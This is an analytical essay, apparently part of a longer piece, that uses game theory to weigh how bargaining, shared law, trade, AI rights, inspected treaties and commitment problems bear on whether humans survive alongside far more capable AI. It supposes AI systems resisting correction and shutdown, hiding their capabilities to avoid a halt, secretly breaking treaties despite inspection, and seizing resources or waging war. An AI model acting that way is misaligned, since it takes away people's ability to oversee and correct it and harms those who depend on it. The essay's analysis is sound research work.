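Humans facing a frozen gap of a thousand to one might be in the position of Hume's creatures. Being able to understand and obey the law would not help, since the creatures can do that too. But Hume's real examples show that a strong party can exaggerate another's weakness, and that a weak party can gain by dividing the strong. He wrote that Europeans' superiority "tempted" them to imagine that Native Americans were such creatures, and to drop even the restraints of humanity. He also thought that women, whom men in many countries barred from owning property, could usually win rights by breaking up the men's alliance. Neither point is very reassuring here, because a mature AI system would be unlikely to misjudge human strength and would probably be better than humans at breaking up alliances.

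Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, defends Hume by arguing that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. One such duty is a father's duty to look after his children, and British parishes in Hume's day were legally required to support the destitute. This is a good defence of Hume's account of how people treat one another, but it offers less reassurance to humans who depend on AI systems, because Hume traced these duties to sympathy, which an AI system might not have.

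### Contractarian replies

Contractarians hold that morality consists of rules that self-interested people would accept because everyone gains from them. The contractarian David Gauthier admitted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to avoid this conclusion. His *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) argued that the usual objection to such theories assumes that only people who contribute may benefit. He later built a game in which self-interested players share with the helpless.

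Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes a game in which a provider produces a good each round and decides how much of it to offer a recipient. An active recipient can destroy the good if the offer is too low, but an inactive one can do nothing. Roles change at random, so a provider may later be an inactive recipient. Everyone does better under a rule that providers give half, enforced by refusing to share with anyone who has broken it. Even a player whose recipients are always inactive gains from the rule, as long as that player is inactive more than about 29% of the time.

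Eriksson objects that the players have no reason to include people who are always inactive. Once the other players can identify these people, they can exclude them, keep the same insurance, and divide the goods among fewer people. If the gap froze, humans would be permanently inactive and easy to identify.

Before maturity, AI systems might have a selfish reason to protect weaker minds, because each new model will soon be obsolete and could need the same protection. At maturity no better model is coming, so this reason disappears. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* similarly concludes that, in general, justice as mutual advantage may protect the vulnerable but can't guarantee their protection.

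### A bargain worse than never having met

A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection is better off than if the gang burnt down the shop, but worse off than if the gang had never arrived. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this difference for humans and AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point), which for humans could be well below what they had before AI.

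In the model, the two sides divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. For his calculations, Mohseni uses the formula

human payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. AI then raises s, and humans can reach 0.63 again with a share of only 1/s. If AI makes human-held resources 100 times as productive, humans need 1% of all resources to be as well off as before.

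What an AI system would concede depends on two other quantities. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help. The cost that humans could impose on it if talks failed, γ, is also a fraction of its full output. An AI system that doesn't care about humans will give up only what they add plus what they could destroy, so humans can be as well off as before only if

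1/s < 1 − θ + γ

| Output that depends on humans (1 − θ) | Output that humans could destroy (γ) | The share conceded is below | Humans are no worse off than before only if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 52% | 2 |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 14 |
| None | 2% | 2% | 50 |
| None | 0.02% | 0.02% | 5,000 |

At technological maturity, AI systems would probably need nothing from humans, so θ would be 1 and humans' only leverage would be γ. γ falls as AI improves. Humans who could destroy two units of output would threaten 2% of an AI system's output if it produced 100 units, but only 0.02% if it produced 10,000. Once AI capability stopped rising, improvements in AI would no longer lower γ, but it could still fall if AI systems kept gathering resources.

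The formula gives the most that humans could get, and they may get much less. Suppose a breakdown would leave them with half of their pre-AI payoff. An AI system with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it was more patient or could act faster, would offer them barely more than that half, and accepting would still be better for them than a breakdown. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that benefited both sides, even if the AI didn't care about humans, was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

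An AI system that needs nothing from humans might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep what they had, but only if the AI system could get everything it wanted without using their resources. Otherwise, it could make them poorer without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

### How much care would be enough

Humans without leverage could still do well if AI systems cared about them. Mohseni calls the weight that an AI system puts on the human payoff its alignment, α, which runs from 0 to 1. The rest of the weight, 1 − α, goes on its own goal. Let κ be the output it gets from one unit of resources, x the share that humans need and b their payoff before AI. Leaving humans that share costs the AI system κx of output and gives humans b, so it's worthwhile for an independent AI system only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx. Rearranging gives a lower bound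 on the alignment required:

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

This bound holds however the two sides bargain. Mohseni also derives the exact requirement for an AI system that has all the bargaining power, and it is somewhat higher than the bound.

| AI output per unit of resources (κ) | Productivity in human hands (s) | Share humans need | Lower bound on α | Required α if AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
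| 100 | 100 | 1% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The changes in α from row to row are more informative than the individual values, which mean little because they depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. Nearly perfect alignment becomes necessary if AI becomes a hundred times as productive and human-held resources don't, but the requirement doesn't change if both improve equally.

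The pessimistic case assumes that as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on each extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans place on it. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. An AI system that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would fit the premise, while one that wanted a million paperclips would not. Among combinations in which AI was very independent, had great bargaining power and could do humans great harm, the median requirement was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

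At maturity, κ would stop growing, so the requirement would settle at some level instead of rising towards 1. That level would depend on how far human productivity had kept up, so humans would have reason to want the best technology even if they never matched AI systems. But people need a minimum of land, food and energy, and Mohseni doubts that this minimum can keep falling as fast as AI finds new uses for resources.

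### Who controls the supply

Even when AI systems depend on people, they may not depend on any particular people. Suppose two countries can supply the same chips. An AI buyer can make them compete until each accepts only slightly more than it would get with no deal. Mohseni proves that this happens whenever there are two or more identical suppliers, however badly the AI system needs the product. People have leverage when they control a chokepoint, a supply that the AI system can't get elsewhere. Competition among AI systems raises what they offer humans, but never above the value of what humans contribute, and that value falls to zero as θ approaches 1.

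In one of his calculations, 5% of the population control the computing that AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay above their pre-AI payoff until it can produce 92% of its output without human help. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it can produce only half its output without help. Most of this difference comes from an assumption that the majority have less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at that point. Still, the warning seems right, and it would also apply to threats. If a small group held all the weapons that could threaten an AI system, the group could make a deal that protected only its own members.

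### The patient autocrat

An AI system strong enough to take everything might still prefer humans to prosper. The economist Henry Thompson bases this argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) on Mancur Olson's theory of autocrats. A roving bandit takes all that a village has, but a bandit who expects to rule the village for life taxes it moderately, because ruined villagers would produce little for him to tax the next year. Olson called this stake in the villagers' output an encompassing interest.

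Let S be what the AI system gets by seizing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from demoralised humans, and T what it gets each year from a tax. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it prefers the tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If seizure brings in 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, while a tax brings in 40 every year, the AI system chooses the tax when its discount factor δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient, since they can back themselves up and needn't die. He therefore warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers favour, could make a powerful system more predatory.

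Humans might also protect themselves from an AI system with no long-term stake in them by producing only enough to live on. The AI system would then have little to steal and would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. Thompson takes this idea from research on traders and bandits in precolonial Africa.

These arguments depend on AI wanting what humans produce. Suppose the AI system could seize the land and power stations, run them itself and earn 50 a year. It would then earn more every year than the 40 it would get from taxation, and greater patience would strengthen the case for seizure. Thompson replies that even an AI system that was better at everything might leave dull work to humans and spend its own time on harder problems. This is comparative advantage, which would give humans something to do but wouldn't ensure that their work was worth more than the land and energy they used.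 Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared.

At maturity, an AI system could presumably design machines that did each dull job with fewer resources than a person would need. Thompson, who mentions self-sufficient AI only briefly, thinks it would have little reason to steal and that humans could pay it to limit any harm it did them. But humans would need to own something it wanted and couldn't easily take.

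Even where the argument works, it guarantees little for the weaker party. Thompson applies the same reasoning to a slave-owner, who feeds and educates slaves if that makes them more profitable. Mohseni observes that very unequal partnerships in nature tend to last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Such an arrangement can be stable for centuries, but few people would want to be in the cattle's position.

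### Shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future robots. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable machines to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for a country with low prices where people respect their property, and they don't need the locals to share their tastes. If the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on income from what they owned.

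The shared law matters because an AI system that robbed humans would weaken the rules that protect its own property from other AI systems. γ could therefore be high even if humans were helpless. Mohseni answers that once humans have lost their leverage, the law must be enforced either by another AI system, in which case it matters whether that system cares about humans, or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a kind of alignment. He is right about the constraint, but an AI enforcer that didn't care about humans might still defend their property, only because it feared that its own could be taken next.

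However, AI systems could agree to exclude humans from an agreement's protections without threatening any AI system. European settlers kept strict property law among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. A gap frozen at a thousand to one would make humans easy to exclude, since even the weakest AI system would be far more capable. In the follow-up *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends mixing humans and AI systems so that many alliances include both, and making institutions treat them alike. Uploads and enhanced people could help if they helped fill every level between unmodified humans and the most capable AI system, because each level would then have a reason to protect the one below.

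A reader of Hanson's first essay asked why engineers who could make machines value obeying the law wouldn't also give them other good values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that trading with the world economy is much less valuable than having it want above all to please you. Both points are fair, but engineers might fail to give AI systems the right values, and a law that also served the AI systems' interests could still protect humans.

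### Treaties with AI enforcers

Human institutions decay partly because the people who run them die and their successors want different things. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how AI could prevent this. The founders of a constitution would train an AI system to enforce it, give that system control of the police and army, and store copies in several places. If the system's reading of the constitution seemed to drift, officials could reload an original copy and ask whether it agreed with the later version.

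Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. A treaty between humans and AI systems would be harder to set up. Humans would have to verify the loyalty of systems far more capable than themselves, and loyalty is much harder to check than a proof.

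MacAskill expects upheavals to be rarer at technological maturity because forecasting will be better and there will be no new inventions. But he thinks arrangements could become permanent before then. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and use those twenty years to secure itself for the next forty.

Even if the gap between humans and AI is stable, the mix of AI systems could still change. Suppose some systems honour a treaty by leaving 1% of their resources to humans, while others secretly keep that 1%, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Mohseni shows that the cheats spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share they save. If inspectors catch 10% of cheats and confiscate half their resources, the expected penalty is 5%, and cheating dies out. The same inspections would fail if the treaty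 reserved 30% for humans, so a smaller share is easier to protect.

The inspectors might themselves be AI systems from the population they inspect. As more of that population cheated, fewer cheats would get caught, and in this example cheating would take over once it had spread to 80% of the population. Cheating would have to stay below that level throughout a treaty meant to last for millions of years, so Mohseni recommends choosing inspectors from outside the population.

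### Stable terms and good terms

Whether an agreement will last and whether it's good for humans are separate questions. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes human-held resources 100 times as productive, the human payoff changes with the human share as follows:

| Human share | Share left to AI | Human payoff, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 62% |
| 1% | 99% | 100% |
| 2% | 98% | 137% |
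| 5% | 95% | 157% |
| 100% | None | 158% |

Suppose humans could destroy 6% of AI output and would lose half of their pre-AI payoff in a conflict. Both sides would then prefer any of the first four divisions to a conflict. If the gap had stopped changing, this would stay true, so any of the four could last. AI's share varies by less than 5% of all resources across these divisions, but humans could end up anywhere from much poorer than before AI to having nearly everything they could use.

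The formula levels off quickly because Mohseni chose a function that does, and 5% would not satisfy people who wanted an equal share of the stars or people who wanted to keep control. In an extension of the model, humans also value being able to correct the AI. The AI has reason to resist correction because it would interfere with its goal. If humans value control and consumption equally, and a correction would make the AI lose everything it hoped to achieve, then an AI with all the bargaining power would accept oversight with a 10% chance of correcting it if its alignment was above 0.17, and oversight with a 90% chance if its alignment was above 0.64. The alignment required doesn't rise with the AI's capability, but the AI must care more about humans to allow more effective oversight.

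If humans were content with an agreement, that would not be good evidence that its terms were fair. MacAskill points out that a future dictator might not need to spy on the population, because technology could produce citizens who sincerely supported the regime. Humans altered in the same way would never ask to renegotiate, even if their share was 0.5% and they could have had 5%.

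## Agreements while the gap widens or closes

When power is shifting, an agreement can fail even though both sides would gain from keeping it. The side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep the terms later, so the other side may decide to act while it can still win. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They developed the idea to explain wars between states, but the same problem could arise between humans and AI systems.

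### Why a rising side can't make a credible promise

War wastes resources, so some division is normally better for both sides than fighting. If a war would destroy 10% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 45% from fighting, so both would prefer to split everything in half. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states have essentially two reasons to fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, because each has a motive to mislead the other about its strength or resolve. Or they may agree about the odds but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

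The lack of trust doesn't require bad intentions. Fearon points out that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it act more boldly in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to give way regardless of any agreement between them. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk one.

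### A worked example

Suppose that a declining side and a rising side divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 now and with probability p later. Fighting in either period reduces its payoff by c, and the side that wins a war now takes both prizes. Fighting now therefore gives the declining side an expected payoff of 2 × 0.8 − c, or 1.6 − c.

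If the declining side waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize. In the second, the rising side will offer no more than the declining side could get by fighting, which is p − c. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + p − c, and the declining side fights if p will be below 0.6. With c at 0.05:

| Later chance of winning, p | Fighting now | Most that waiting can yield | Result |
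|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.55 | 1.65 | Peace is possible |
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 1.55 | Indifferent |
| 0.4 | 1.55 | 1.35 | War |

The war in the bottom row leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. If fighting also reduces the rising side's payoff by 0.05, the declining side can expect 1.55 from war and the rising side 0.35. If the declining side instead took the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second, they would get 1.6 and 0.4. But when the second period arrived, the rising side could offer 0.35 instead of 0.6, and both sides know this from the start.

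The example assumes that both sides know the odds, care only about their average winnings, and value the later prize as much as the earlier one. It also assumes that one war settles everything and that no court or ally can enforce a promise. The rising side sets the later terms, which makes war more likely. If the declining side set them, it could demand p + 0.05, because the rising side would also rather avoid the losses from fighting. The threshold would then drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

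*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which war is unavoidable, whoever sets the terms. War breaks out if what the rising side could secure by fighting grows, in one period, by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. For example, it breaks out if what the rising side could secure grows from 0.35 to 0.55 while peace would save only 0.1.

A side that is already weak has less reason to fight early. If its current chance of winning is w, it fights only if p will be below 2w − 1. If w is 0.5 or less, it never fights early.

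### Sudden and gradual shifts

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose that ten prizes remain instead of two, and that the declining side's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.7 before the second. Fighting now yields 8 − c and waiting yields at most 1 + 9 × 0.7 − c, or 7.3 − c, so the declining side fights. With only two prizes, the same fall was harmless. If the fall is instead spread over nine equal steps, the chance is still about 0.789 after the first step, and waiting can yield up to 8.1 − c. The rising side can then keep the peace by handing over 90% of the first prize and slightly less of each later one.

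A longer future makes sudden shifts more dangerous, because more depends on who is stronger afterwards. With 1,001 prizes left, the declining side would fight over any sudden fall of more than 0.0002. A civilisation at technological maturity might have millions of years of prizes left to divide.

More destructive wars make peace easier to keep. In one version of Powell's model, the declining side sets the terms and war destroys a fraction d of everything. If both sides are very patient, they fight when the chance of winning shifts by more than d / (1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20% of everything, but only about one point if it would destroy 1%. In this respect, a cyberattack that left everything intact would threaten an agreement more than weapons that ruined what the winner hoped to take.

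Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. Powell describes Fearon's result that two states dividing territory never fight if each small concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly. The rising state takes one small piece after another, and the other state never has enough reason to resist. But if one piece contains a mountain pass that would sharply improve its owner's odds, the states may fight over it.

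### If the gap widens

If AI systems are gaining power, humans are the declining side and may have reason to stop AI early, by banning further training or shutting down data centres, even if they never expect it to attack them. In the two-period example, humans have no reason to try once their chance of success is less than even. The danger of a clash is therefore greatest while humans are still strong but expect to weaken quickly.

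The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow quickly. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. He thinks sudden gains are among the most dangerous. A rising side that expects an attack may also strike first. In the worked example, though, it has only a 20% chance of winning now, so it would do better to hide its growth. Mohseni warns that a rule to halt highly capable AI would give even well-meaning systems a reason to hide what they can do.

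Goldstein also expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The war could also be hard to limit, because human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians and cities, but AI systems might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return.

An AI system's right to improve itself could be as hard to negotiate as the mountain pass. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement allows a limited shift in power. The same is true of an off-switch, which weakens any AI system that accepts it. Goldstein seems too pessimistic if AI improves smoothly, because Fearon's result about territory suggests that the parties could then agree on a series of small steps, each with something for humans in return. But he is right that a limited concession would not stay limited if one more step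 might suddenly enable an AI system to defeat everyone.

At technological maturity, the gap would widen only as AI systems acquired more resources, and much of this growth might be gradual enough for peaceful bargaining. Taking control of the Sun's unclaimed energy could be a sudden jump, though, so the parties would need to agree on who owned it before anyone could collect it.

Countries face a similar problem with one another. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. An agreement between humans and AI systems might therefore come too late to prevent a war among humans over AI.

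### If the gap closes

If people are catching up, AI systems are the declining side and have a reason to block human enhancement. Suppose that enhancement would reduce the power ratio from 3,200 to 32, and that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power. The AI systems' chance would fall from 99.97% to about 97%. By the rule for two periods, they would fight to prevent any fall below 99.94%. Such a small drop is enough because they could already take nearly everything, so humans have almost nothing extra to offer them in the first period.

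The threshold changes if AI systems also set the later terms, as they probably would with a 97% chance of winning. If fighting reduced their payoff by 0.05, they would then accept a fall in their chance of winning to 95%. Humans' ability to inflict losses could therefore protect their freedom to enhance themselves, even if they had no realistic chance of winning a war.

However, AI systems might not need to fight. They could stop helping with research into uploading, or decline to sell the computers that uploads need. They would lose little by doing so, and people might struggle to prove that they were slowing the research on purpose. An agreement could set dates by which AI systems must deliver particular tools, but that would help only if somebody knew how long the work should take.

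Humans would also struggle to commit to restraint. Unmodified people might sincerely promise never to demand a larger share, but their enhanced successors might vote to demand one anyway. As security, AI systems could insist on keeping control of the hardware that uploaded humans run on. This might persuade the AI systems to allow enhancement, but the uploads would then live at their mercy.

### Trade and legal rights

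Regular trade gives both sides something to lose from a war. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein build on this in a law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer may delete or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the developer's, so the system has reason to resist, and people have reason to expect resistance. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

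Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not solve this, in their view, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would fail too, since after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue. They propose instead letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for injuries. People might, for example, trade computing time for a cancer treatment. Courts can enforce bargains of this size, and either side would lose the prospect of billions more if it attacked.

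In the two-period example, if peaceful trade is worth an extra 0.3 to the declining side in the first period, waiting yields up to 1.3 + p − c. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the side whose chance of winning was going to fall to 0.4 no longer fights. Trade in the second period helps less, because the rising side can demand most of the gains.

In Salib and Goldstein's model with trade, peace is possible but not certain, because each side should cooperate if it expects the other to, but attack if it expects an attack. They hope legal rights would signal which to expect. They also recognise that AI systems could use their earnings to become more dangerous, so they suggest that the law should protect an AI system's property only while it refrains from this. They would not give AI systems an unrestricted right to copy themselves.

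They limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, meaning roughly human level with a wide margin on either side. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. At the extreme, they write, "no human-AI cooperation is possible". Goldstein's paper on war has the same limit. He compares vastly stronger AI systems to people who step on anthills, since neither would need to bargain.

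Salib and Goldstein think AI could go far beyond human ability before reaching this limit, because of comparative advantage. They allow an exception when AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, because keeping people alive could then cost more than their work is worth. They add that powerful AI might end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. At technological maturity, though, no such inventions would be left to make, so their exception could become the normal case. Trade is therefore more promising as a way to keep the peace before maturity than as a permanent protection afterwards.

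### Terms that follow power

A treaty could adjust each side's share automatically as that side's disagreement point changed, so that neither side would gain by breaking the treaty when the balance of power shifted.

But the adjustment doesn't help a side that expects to decline, because it guarantees the loss that side wants to avoid. In the worked example with p at 0.4, a treaty that followed the odds would give the declining side 0.8 now and 0.4 later, or 1.2 in total, while fighting now yields 1.55.

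Indexed terms work better when nobody knows which way power will shift. If the chance of 0.8 is equally likely to become 0.6 or 1, the treaty is worth 1.6 on average, slightly more than fighting. The parties would still need to agree on a measure of power. Either could exaggerate its strength to claim a larger share, and both would have a reason to keep building weapons.

### Limiting the rise

A rising side may gain by limiting its own growth in power. If the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 0.4, there will be a war, and the rising side can expect only 0.35. If the rising side limits its growth so that the chance falls only to 0.6, and also gives up the whole first prize, the declining side is just willing to wait, and the rising side gets 0.45 in the second period. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory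 was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

Goldstein's version of the agreement would cap improvements in AI capability. After maturity, the parties would need to limit resources instead. For example, AI systems could keep the ratio of new solar collectors fixed by giving humans one for every nine they build for themselves. This fails if AI systems can build collectors in secret, or if humans can't defend the ones they receive. A cap on software would be even harder to enforce.

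### Binding commitments made in advance

If the rising side could bind itself to give up 0.6 of the second prize, there would be no reason to fight. This requires an outside party or mechanism that can hold it to the promise after it has become stronger. If AI systems are the rising side, humans would have to set this up while they still had leverage, and it would have to withstand systems that might later be far more capable than its designers. Enforcement is easier if people are the rising side, because the AI systems that want the guarantee are already strong enough to enforce it.

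Handing something over immediately is safer than promising it. If star systems turn out to be much easier to hold than to take, AI systems could let humans occupy their share before the balance shifted, so humans wouldn't have to trust anyone to deliver it later. The handover wouldn't guarantee that humans keep their share if it could be taken back through persuasion or hacking instead of military force, or if the new owners all stayed on Earth.

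### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Two rivals may agree to share before either knows which of them will win. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China racing to build superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20%, because the first resources it gains are worth far more to it than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. The rival with an 80% chance gains too, since a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and the gamble 0.8.

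Humans and AI systems could make a similar agreement before they knew whether the gap would widen or close. But an AI system that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value a fifth of all resources exactly one fifth as much as all of them. It would then gain nothing from the insurance, only from avoiding the losses of a fight. The AI systems that eventually hold power may also not exist yet, in which case they can't sign, and they might not honor what earlier models accepted.

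The opportunity for an agreement disappears once the winner is known, because the winner no longer has a reason to share. Even an agreement signed before then is only a promise by whoever wins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard. They hope AI could help, but the loser would need to be sure that the AI would still enforce the agreement against the winner.
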